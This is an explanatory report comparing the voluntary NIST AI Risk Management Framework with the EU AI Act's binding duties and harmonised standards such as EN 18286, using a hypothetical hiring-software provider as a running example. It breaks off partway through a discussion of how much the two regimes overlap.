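# The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act's Harmonised Standards: Voluntary Guidance Compared with Binding Law

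## The NIST framework: what it asks of organisations and why it is voluntary

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the U.S. Department of Commerce, published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The framework is a voluntary list of outcomes for managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that build or use certain AI systems, and European standards bodies write optional technical standards to help those companies comply.

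Everyone within a law's scope has to comply with it, and an authority or court can penalise those who do not. A technical standard is a specification, usually written by a committee of companies and experts, with requirements precise enough for an assessor to check a product or organisation against them. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A framework of outcomes is looser than a standard because it describes conditions an organisation should bring about but lets the organisation decide how, how far and in what order.

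A law could forbid a company from selling software that ranks job applicants until it has tested the software for discrimination. A standard could specify the test, the sample size and the contents of the report. The AI RMF instead recommends that the company evaluate the software for bias and record what it finds.

### Where the framework came from

Congress ordered NIST to develop the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST began with a request for information, then published a concept paper and two drafts for comment and held three workshops. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, drafting took 18 months, and more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed.

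NIST planned for the framework to be voluntary before it published a draft. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper*, on which comments closed in January 2022, described a framework "intended for voluntary use". In the final text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST says it wants the framework to be "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". An appendix adds that it should be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive".

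The framework is voluntary partly for practical reasons. NIST works on measurement and standards and does not regulate companies. It also wanted one text to serve organisations of every size in every sector, and it holds that the acceptable level of risk varies with the use. In 2023 NIST saw no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure the risk or trustworthiness of AI, and a binding requirement is hard to enforce without an agreed test. NIST acknowledged that using the AI RMF alone will not give an organisation the right incentives. Those have to come from senior management or from outside the framework.

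### Seven characteristics and four functions

NIST defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences. To say what good risk management should achieve, it names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable: evidence shows that the system does its intended job, and it keeps doing it
- safe: the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
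- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs
- explainable and interpretable: they can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their data
- fair, with harmful bias managed

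Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics. The characteristics can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse, and a more accurate model may be harder to interpret. Analysis can show how large such a trade-off is, but according to NIST it cannot determine how to resolve it, because that depends on the values at stake in each case.

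The working part of the document, the Core, has four functions. NIST divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories. The tables list 72 subcategories in all.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and a culture of risk management | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
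| Measure | Tests and tracks the risks it found under Map | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, responds to them and decides whether to go ahead | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

The Govern function applies across the other three. After setting it up, most users would start with Map, though NIST lets organisations carry out the functions in any order and choose only some of the subcategories.

A subcategory typically describes a finished state of affairs without naming anyone responsible for it. Govern 1.1, for instance, reads "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." Standards bodies conventionally mark a requirement with the word "shall", which occurs once in the four tables, in a sample instruction that a developer might write for a system.

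NIST gives more concrete advice in the Playbook, an online companion to the framework that offers a short explanation of each subcategory, suggested actions and questions for the organisation to answer in its records. On NIST's *Measure* page, the suggestions for Measure 1.1, which concerns the choice of metrics, include defining acceptable limits for a system's performance and recording the metrics that the organisation considered but did not use. For Measure 2.2, which concerns tests that involve people, NIST suggests breaking results down by race, age, gender and ability, among other things. These are sensible instructions for an engineer, but none gives a figure for an acceptable limit. They are also optional even for organisations that adopt the voluntary framework, since NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety" and invites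 organisations to use as many or as few suggestions as they like.

### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. The most developed one is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to the main framework. It covers systems that produce text, images, sound or other content. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden and published it in July 2024.

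The profile begins with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Several concern what a system might produce or help someone to do: information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, violent or hateful content, sexual abuse imagery, cyberattacks, and false or misleading information at scale. Others are breaches of privacy, infringement of intellectual property, environmental damage, harmful bias, over-reliance on a system, and untraceable third-party components. The last is confabulation, the confident presentation of false content, which most people call hallucination. NIST included only risks for which it saw empirical evidence in mid-2024 and left out speculative ones about more advanced systems.

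NIST suggests 212 actions for managing these risks, spread over 49 of the 72 subcategories. Each action has a code and one or more tags for the risks it addresses. The code GV-1.3-002, for example, marks the second action under Govern 1.3.

Confabulation shows how the parts connect. NIST's own example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. In the hiring software, a language model might credit an applicant with a degree they never took. Under Govern 1.3, the organisation sets minimum performance thresholds and checks them before it approves deployment. Under Measure 2.5, it verifies the sources and citations in the system's outputs before and after release. Under Manage 4.1, it monitors the deployed system and evaluates whether the monitoring works. No action under Map is tagged as confabulation. One suggests fact-checking techniques, but NIST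 tagged it as information integrity, so a company searching for the confabulation tag would miss it. The profile sets no maximum rate of false statements and leaves the organisation to choose its own thresholds.

### The hiring software under the framework

Suppose the company decides to use the AI RMF. One subcategory from each function is enough to see what the work involves.

The company might begin with Govern 1.1, which covers legal requirements. In the Playbook, NIST warns that design failures may create legal risk in employment-related uses that affect people with disabilities, and suggests that organisations keep track of the law in their sector and align their risk management with it. The company would list the anti-discrimination laws that apply to it and its customers, which are binding whether or not it uses the AI RMF.

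Under Map 1.5, the company sets its own limit: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives. NIST tells organisations to follow any limits that already exist in law or in their sector and, where there are none, to define reasonable ones themselves. The Playbook entry, reproduced on myctrl.tools, adds that a decision to go ahead should be independent of anyone's financial interest in the outcome, which is a lot to expect of a company that earns its money by selling the software.

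Measure 2.11 covers bias. Apart from a cross-reference to Map, its full text is "Fairness and bias … are evaluated and results are documented." NIST uses "bias" to mean more than prejudice and distinguishes three types, all of which could affect the software. Past hiring records may carry an employer's old habits into the rankings, which is systemic bias. The training data may contain too few older applicants, which is statistical bias. A recruiter may trust the top of the list simply because a computer produced it, which is human-cognitive bias.

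If the software shortlisted 30 of every 100 men who applied and 21 of every 100 women, the women's rate would be 70 per cent of the men's. NIST's *Managing Bias in AI* (2022) quotes the "four-fifths rule" from U.S. federal guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate counts as a sign of adverse impact, so the software would fail. Even this test does not settle a lawsuit, since NIST reported that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must show that a gap matters in practice as well as statistically. Measure 2.11, however, sets no numerical threshold. The company achieves the outcome by evaluating and recording the gap, whether the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's or 99 per cent.

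The company also chooses how to measure fairness. If a generative model reads the applications, the Generative AI Profile is relevant, in which NIST suggests several fairness metrics for use "where appropriate". These include demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that the software selects, and equal opportunity, which compares the share of each group's qualified members that it selects. If 50 of the 100 men and 35 of the 100 women are qualified, and the software shortlists 60 per cent of the qualified people in each group and nobody else, it selects 30 per cent of all the men and 21 per cent of all the women. It then satisfies equal opportunity but misses demographic parity by nine percentage points, and the company could truthfully report either result.

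The last step is Manage 1.1, the decision whether development or deployment should proceed. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that the organisation weigh the system's risks against its benefits and ask whether AI is the right solution to the problem. Where a system presents unacceptable risk, for example because severe harm is already occurring, NIST writes that development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. In most less serious cases, the company judges what is acceptable by the tolerance it wrote down under Map 1.5. If it decided that a ratio of 70 per cent was tolerable, it can release the software and still have followed every step.

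The AI RMF does not provide for inspection or certification, and the company does not have to send its records to NIST or show them to the applicants it ranks. Measure 1.3 calls for review by people who were not the system's front-line developers, but they may be the company's own staff. A conscientious company gets a list of questions it might not have thought to ask and a file it can show to a customer. But a company can also fill in the same headings carelessly and still say, accurately enough, that it uses the NIST framework. The framework does not show how often each happens, because in 2023 NIST left the evaluation of its effectiveness to future work.

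### The revision

Version 1.0 is still the current text. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", according to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* page.

Read literally, the instruction would probably change little of version 1.0. The words "misinformation" and "climate change" do not appear in it, though a separate document, the Generative AI Profile, covers misinformation. Version 1.0 does mention diversity, equity and inclusion, most prominently in the category Govern 3, which gives them priority in staffing an organisation's risk work. A broad reading of the instruction could also affect Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. Measure 2.11, the subcategory that matters most for the hiring software, could stay unchanged because it covers fairness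 and bias, which the instruction does not name. This is a guess from the wording, and NIST may interpret the instruction differently.

In slides from late March, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as work still ahead. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page offers version 1.0 for download with a note that it "is being revised". The agency has published no new text there, so descriptions of a "version 1.1" or "2.0" are not based on a NIST document. A September 2026 order also directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of AI, and NIST's landing page for the subject is now titled *Super intelligence*.

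NIST is extending the framework into new areas. On April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, which, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), covers sectors such as energy, water and transportation. The note (Sheh and Stanley, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*) concerns AI in both information technology and the industrial control systems that run physical equipment. The profile is meant to point operators to specific risk management practices to consider when they adopt AI.

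## The EU AI Act: how optional standards support binding duties

If the company sells its hiring software in the European Union, it can no longer choose which outcomes to pursue. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to it as a provider, meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. This includes companies based in the United States that sell in the EU. A provider can still choose how to meet its duties, and one way is to follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law.

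### What the Act requires

The Act's main duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system itself, and Article 17 covers how the provider runs its organisation.

| Article | What the provider must do | Harmonised standard, late October 2026 |
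|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | In development |
| 10 | Manage the data used for training and testing, and examine them for bias | In development |
| 11 | Write technical documentation before the system goes on sale | No separate standard requested |
| 12 | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | In development |
| 13 | Give customers instructions and information about the system's limits | In development |
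| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | In development |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | In development |
| 17 | Run a quality management system | EN 18286, listed in October 2026 |

These legal duties are too general for an engineer to build a product from. Article 15, for instance, contains no accuracy figure. Since 1985, EU lawmakers have put "essential requirements" in product law and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

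### From a request to a legal presumption

The process begins with a formal request from the Commission. In May 2023, before the Act was final, it asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. In June 2025, it replaced this request (M/593) with a new one (M/613). The Commission lists ten areas in its published answers on standardisation: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, which is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act before anyone sells or uses it.

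JTC 21, a joint committee of the two organisations, writes the drafts. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials had registered as observers by February 2026. They explain the law and point out problems, but do not vote or draft. Anyone may comment on a draft during a public enquiry.

The Commission then reviews the finished text. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, the reviewers check whether the standard agrees with the law, whether it leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. In a trial review of all the drafts in February 2025, about a dozen officials found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Under another item on the checklist, requirements should concern the product and not the company's competence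 or resources. This seems awkward for AI because a quality management standard is about the company almost by definition.

If the Commission is satisfied, it lists the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Article 40 attaches a presumption of conformity only to listed standards, so authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. In its published answers, the Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts the system has to disprove its conformity. In the reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that manufacturers who rely on listed standards are "automatically deemed compliant", which is too strong if an authority can still prove otherwise.

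A member state or the European Parliament can also object that a listed standard does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the listing.

### Doing without the standards

A provider may ignore every harmonised standard without breaking the law, but its technical documentation must then describe in detail how it met the requirements. It could use an international standard, a customer's specification or its own method. It would lose the presumption of conformity, so if an authority asked why its tests for bias were adequate, it would have to make the full case itself. A large company with its own lawyers and researchers may find that tolerable, but a small one will probably want to use the standard.

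Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications as a substitute for harmonised standards, with the same presumption of conformity. It may adopt them if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request or do not adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no listed standard for the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications are less optional than standards because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

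CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, which satisfies one of these conditions, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plan for common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

Standards can also affect who checks the system. Under Article 43, providers of most systems on the Annex III list, including hiring software, assess their own conformity whether or not they follow a standard. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess conformity. If the high-risk duties applied today, every provider of such a biometric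 system would need one, because the standards for Articles 9 to 15 are unfinished. For AI inside a regulated product, the check follows the law on that product.

Under Article 99, national authorities can fine a provider that breaches its duties up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. The fine for giving authorities incorrect information can reach €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

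### EN 18286, the first standard

So far one standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It contains requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and links it mainly to Article 17.

Article 17 requires a provider to have written policies and procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and managers' responsibilities, among other things. The company with the hiring software would have to decide who approves a new version, who investigates a complaint and where the test records go. If it follows EN 18286, it gets the presumption for the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. A listed standard has an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's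 provisions, so the company can check how far the presumption extends.

Any presumption of conformity that EN 18286 gives does not extend to the requirements for the AI system itself. The subjects overlap, because Article 17 requires the provider to include its Article 9 risk management in the quality system. But an orderly procedure for managing data does not show that the data are good, so a company could follow EN 18286 fully and still sell software that breaches Article 10's data requirements.

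CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The British standards body BSI announced its publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). Companies could then buy and follow the standard, but doing so gave them no presumption of conformity until 14 October, when the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 listing the standard took effect. The Commission can attach restrictions to a listing, so a provider should read the decision alongside the standard.

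The other requested standards were still in development in October, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated that month.

### The hiring software under the Act

The company first has to establish whether its software is high-risk. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not those that profile people. Software that ranks applicants by their personal characteristics profiles them, so it is not exempt.

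The company then works through Articles 9 to 15. Suppose the software still shortlists 21 of every 100 women and 30 of every 100 men. Under Article 10, the company must examine its data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The Act has no equivalent of the American four-fifths rule, and Article 9 leaves the company to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. On this point the law gives the company nearly as much discretion as the NIST framework does. But an authority can demand the company's records, disagree with its judgement and order it to correct the software or take it off the market.

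To test whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority, the company may need to know which applicants belong to it, but EU data protection law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The AI Act lets a provider use this data to detect and correct bias where that is strictly necessary and strict safeguards are in place. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, state that providers should be able to rely on this permission before the high-risk duties begin. The regulation also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, since an employer can introduce bias too.

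The remaining requirements affect the design. The software has to keep logs, and employers need instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks. A recruiter must be able to understand the ranking well enough to disregard it, and Article 14 mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Meanwhile, the company sets up its quality management system, whether or not it follows EN 18286, and writes the technical documentation.

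The company's own staff then carry out the conformity assessment. They verify that the quality system meets Article 17, examine the documentation against the requirements, and check that the design process matches the documentation. The company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and applies the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU law and can be digital for software. It registers itself and the system in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

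The company can now sell the software without outside testing. The CE marking on hiring software is the provider's own statement of compliance, though a false one has legal consequences. After the sale, the company must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents.

### Late standards and later deadlines

All of this was to apply to hiring software from 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC were to deliver the standards by April 2025, which would have left companies more than a year to use them. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

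Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations for *European AI Standards* (2025). Companies said that the time between the publication of the standards and the start of the duties would be too short, and that compliance would be costly, particularly for small firms. The study also found that large companies were better able to take part in the drafting. The sample is small, and companies have an interest in describing regulation as expensive. But they were right about the timing, because none of the standards had been listed by the start of August 2026.

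In autumn 2025 the standards bodies tried to speed up the work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that their Technical Board, which oversees the whole standards programme, took two decisions to support JTC 21. Under the measures that CEN and CENELEC announced in October, a small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed the public enquiry could be published without the usual final vote. Experts in JTC 21 objected that this bypassed the consensus on which standards depend. The objection is serious because people accept privately written rules partly because everyone affected had a chance to contest them. However, the standards bodies had little time left, and a better procedure would not have helped providers who needed the text by August if it finished too late.

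Lawmakers eventually postponed the high-risk duties through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That was six days before the duties would have begun. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

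In the recitals, lawmakers give the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, along with member states' delays in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act needs. Providers did not need the standards to comply, yet lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the standards were missing, so calling a standard optional can be misleading.

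### The dispute over who writes them

The experts of JTC 21 meet in private. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites data protection and copyright as reasons for not releasing minutes and lists of members. CEO, which monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public should know whom each expert works for. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, with published minutes and declared interests.

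Case law supported the complaint. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. The Commission replied that this reasoning applies only once a standard is in the Official Journal. It said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. By the Commission's reasoning, EN 18286 became part of EU law in October 2026, so the public now has a strong claim to read it, though the discussions that shaped it remain closed.

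The Commission responded to the charge of industry dominance by citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence because the results are on a platform closed to the public, the Commission holds no official statistics, and the membership list does not show employers. An "independent" may also be a consultant with industrial clients, and a headcount does not show who has paid time to write drafts. The Commission argued more convincingly that companies will use the standards and have much of the necessary expertise, though this justifies their presence more than secrecy about who they are.

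Some civil society groups take part. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that a JTC 21 meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 had around 200 registered participants, including representatives of consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses.

Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the inquiry into Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and properly reviews their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies more open, and added a series of non-binding suggestions.

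### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). There are no harmonised standards for these rules. The European Parliament's briefing notes that the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026.

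Until standards exist, providers that sign a voluntary code of practice can use it to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies and civil society, and the Commission has endorsed it. Providers that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The code carries no presumption of conformity, so even signatories that follow it have less legal protection than they would have under a listed standard.

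The code is sometimes no more precise than the law. Under Commitment 8, providers of the most capable models must assign four responsibilities for large-scale risks within the company: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work of managing them, and giving assurance that this work is effective. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It concentrates on the four responsibilities, where clarification was most needed, and includes a detailed checklist for assigning them.

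## Crosswalks: what matches between the two and what does not

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another, so that someone who knows the AI RMF can find the related articles of the AI Act. It can help a company that already keeps records under the AI RMF work out how many of them it can reuse for the Act.

Crosswalks have no legal effect. An authority that checks hiring software applies the Act itself, and following a crosswalk gives the provider no presumption of conformity. NIST cautions on its *Crosswalk Documents* page that listing a crosswalk does not mean that it endorses the other text or that either text fully covers the other.

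### The official work

NIST has released only one table comparing the AI RMF with the AI Act, a "Draft for Comment" published on the same day as the framework in January 2023. For each of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, the table lists related words from four other texts: the OECD's recommendation on AI, the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, an executive order on federal agencies' use of AI, and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Next to "fair, with harmful bias managed", the entry for the Act is "non-discrimination". The table matches only vocabulary and gives no article numbers, so the company with the hiring software would learn from it only that both texts cover discrimination. It also predates the final Act, which lawmakers adopted in June 2024.

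The *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), from the Trade and Technology Council that the EU and the United States set up in 2021, proposed common terms, cooperation on international standards, a public collection of metrics, a tracker of AI risks and compatible tests. A compatible test for bias would have let a company test once for both markets. But the two sides acknowledged that they might disagree on who should assess risk, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how to balance regulation with voluntary measures. The roadmap did not try to settle these questions, which are the main differences between the AI RMF and the Act.

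The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2023, lists 65 common terms. Both sides adopted the definition of "profiling" in EU data protection law. This term matters for hiring software because systems that profile people cannot be exempted from the high-risk category. The experts did not aim for complete harmonisation and left out terms that lawmakers were still debating. The Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition*, from April 2024, added 13 terms and amended 24 after receiving 34 outside contributions. The experts took the lack of comments on 24 of the original terms as evidence of an emerging consensus, but with so few contributions, it may only mean that nobody had much to say about them.

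The NIST framework also connects to Europe indirectly, through the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose work CEN and CENELEC can adopt. NIST (2023) calls alignment with international standards a top priority. NIST lists crosswalks to ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment and ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems for AI. INCITS, a U.S. standards committee, wrote the current versions of the first two in August 2025, and Microsoft supplied the third. Some of Microsoft's matches are loose. For example, in the copy that NIST hosts, Govern 1.7, on retiring AI systems safely, is paired with guidance on "AI system operation and monitoring".

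Neither NIST nor the EU appears to have mapped the AI RMF to the Act as adopted. In June 2026 the old table was still the only EU entry on NIST's list of crosswalks. EN 18286 was published the following month, and it seems to have no official crosswalk either. NIST requires the other text in a crosswalk to be available free of charge, and CEN and CENELEC sell their standards. This rule may be an obstacle, although NIST lists crosswalks to ISO standards, which are also sold.

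The joint work lost political support when President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Minutes obtained by Euronews (2024) show that two months earlier the Commission expected the technical working group to continue but did not know whether there was the "political will" to keep the Council going. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Future of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2025) reports that many observers saw only limited progress after six ministerial meetings. Neither side seems to have formally closed the Council. However, Scott's *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust* (2026) describes how, by August 2026, distrust had ruled out cooperation on digital policy even where the two sides' priorities overlapped.

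### Risk to the company and risk to people

The route through ISO standards has another problem. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, which examines what the Act needs from standards and gives its authors' own views. The paper finds that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. The Act is supposed to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

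The two aims can lead to different decisions. Suppose the company expects to spend €50,000 a year on discrimination claims over its hiring software, while a fix would cost €200,000 a year. A manager who considers only the company's objectives may leave the software alone, even though it would continue to harm women by ranking them too low.

The Joint Research Centre also wants standards to cover the product throughout its life, as well as the organisation behind it. The requirements should be clear enough to verify, and a document that contains only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. For human oversight, for example, a standard should explain how to test whether the people in charge can prevent harm. The Centre does not expect one accuracy threshold for every system. It thought that a forthcoming ISO/IEC document on transparency could be a solid foundation, and that parts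 of ISO/IEC 42001 might be usable even though its aims differ from the Act's.

They did not discuss the AI RMF, and their main objection does not apply well to it, because NIST lists harm to people alongside harm to organisations. The EU–U.S. roadmap also describes the framework as a way to manage "both enterprise and societal risks". A company that carries out the Map function properly has to think about the applicants.

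However, the roadmap also describes the AI RMF as helping organisations determine "their acceptable levels of risk". The company therefore still decides how much harm to applicants it will accept, and no authority can overrule that decision the way one could under the Act. The objection to mere guidance applies fully to the AI RMF, so even if CEN and CENELEC republished it unchanged, it could not support a presumption of conformity.

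### The articles side by side

Two studies from 2026 go further than the official tables. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares the AI RMF, the Act and ISO/IEC 42001 and sorts their contents into eight subject areas. *UGAF-ITS* (2026), which concerns AI in transport, matches the same three texts down to individual paragraphs and subcategories. The matches below apply their results to the hiring software, with a few adjustments.

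| Article of the Act | Closest part of the AI RMF | What the company could reuse | What it would still owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Map, Measure and Manage | Its list of possible harms to applicants, its test results and its decision on each risk | Tests against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand, and updates throughout the software's life |
| 10, data | Map 2.3 on data selection; Measure 2.11 on bias | Notes on where the hiring records came from, and selection rates for each group | Evidence that the data are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and measures against bias |
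| 14, human oversight | Govern 3.2 and Map 3.5 on oversight; Manage 2.4 on switching systems off | Its division of tasks between people and software, and its shutdown procedure | Features that let an employer's recruiter understand, override or stop the ranking |
| 17, quality management | Govern | Its policies, lists of responsibilities and training records | A documented system that covers every item in Article 17, including incident reports and contact with authorities |

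Measure 2.11 is a weaker match for Article 10 than it appears. Under that measure, the company records the gap between women's and men's selection rates, which describes the software's output. Article 10 concerns the data, so the company also has to check the hiring records, for instance to find out whether they contain too few women or whether past recruiters marked women down. The selection rates are a good reason to check, but they do not satisfy the article.

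A company can achieve the AI RMF's outcomes for human oversight with a policy for its own staff, but Article 14 of the Act requires it to design the software so that someone at a different company, such as a recruiter, can oversee it. *UGAF-ITS* found human oversight one of the harder subjects to merge, because Article 14 describes the means of intervention in more detail than the other two texts being merged.

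Dhiman also notes that the two instruments classify risk differently. If the company's tests showed that women's selection rate was 99 per cent of men's, it could fairly record a low risk of bias in its AI RMF file. Every high-risk duty would still apply, because the Act classifies the software by its use. Dhiman advises keeping both assessments on record, so that a favourable measurement does not displace the legal classification.

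### Duties with no counterpart

The AI RMF has no real equivalent to the formal steps the company must take before and after it sells in the EU, mostly because these involve a public authority or a legal declaration. The steps include completing the conformity assessment, applying the CE marking, registering, appointing an EU representative, reporting serious incidents and giving the authorities documentation when they ask for it.

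Incident reporting comes closest to a match. Under Manage 4.3, an organisation tells affected communities and others involved with the system about incidents and records how it responded. Dhiman therefore pairs the Manage function with the Act's articles on monitoring and incident reports. But the AI RMF does not require a report to any authority. The Act can require one for a serious incident, which includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a company that discovers its software has discriminated against applicants may have to report itself.

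The NIST framework also covers subjects that, for providers of high-risk systems, the Act mostly leaves to voluntary codes of conduct. Measure 2.12 covers a system's environmental impact, and Govern 3.1 calls for a diverse team to make decisions about risk.

### General-purpose models

The closest European equivalent of NIST's Generative AI Profile is the code of practice for general-purpose models. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, find that the code shares its core principles with voluntary frameworks, including NIST's, but is more prescriptive. Signatories get a standard form for documenting their models. Providers of the most capable models must also set risk thresholds in advance, assess the risks at planned points in development and send a report to the EU's AI Office. NIST lets organisations choose among the profile's suggested actions. A provider that breaches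 the legal duties behind the code can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A hiring-software company that buys a language model from someone else can use the profile, whereas the code is for the model's provider, and its drafters expected the safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), published by a Berkeley research centre, is closer to the code in scope because it adapts the AI RMF to the models themselves. It also has a separate mapping to standards and regulations.

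### Estimates of overlap

Some vendors give a single figure for the overlap. In *NIST AI RMF vs EU AI Act*, Braidwood, chief executive of the vendor GLACIS, writes that organisations already using the AI RMF are about 60–70 per cent of the way to complying with the Act. Such a figure is of little use without a list of the duties it counts and a rule for deciding when two provisions match.

*UGAF-ITS* provides both. The study breaks its three texts into 154 items: 37 from the Act, 62 from the AI RMF and 55 from ISO/IEC 42001. It then puts three questions to each possible pair:

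- Do both items call for the same action on the same thing, such as a risk register?
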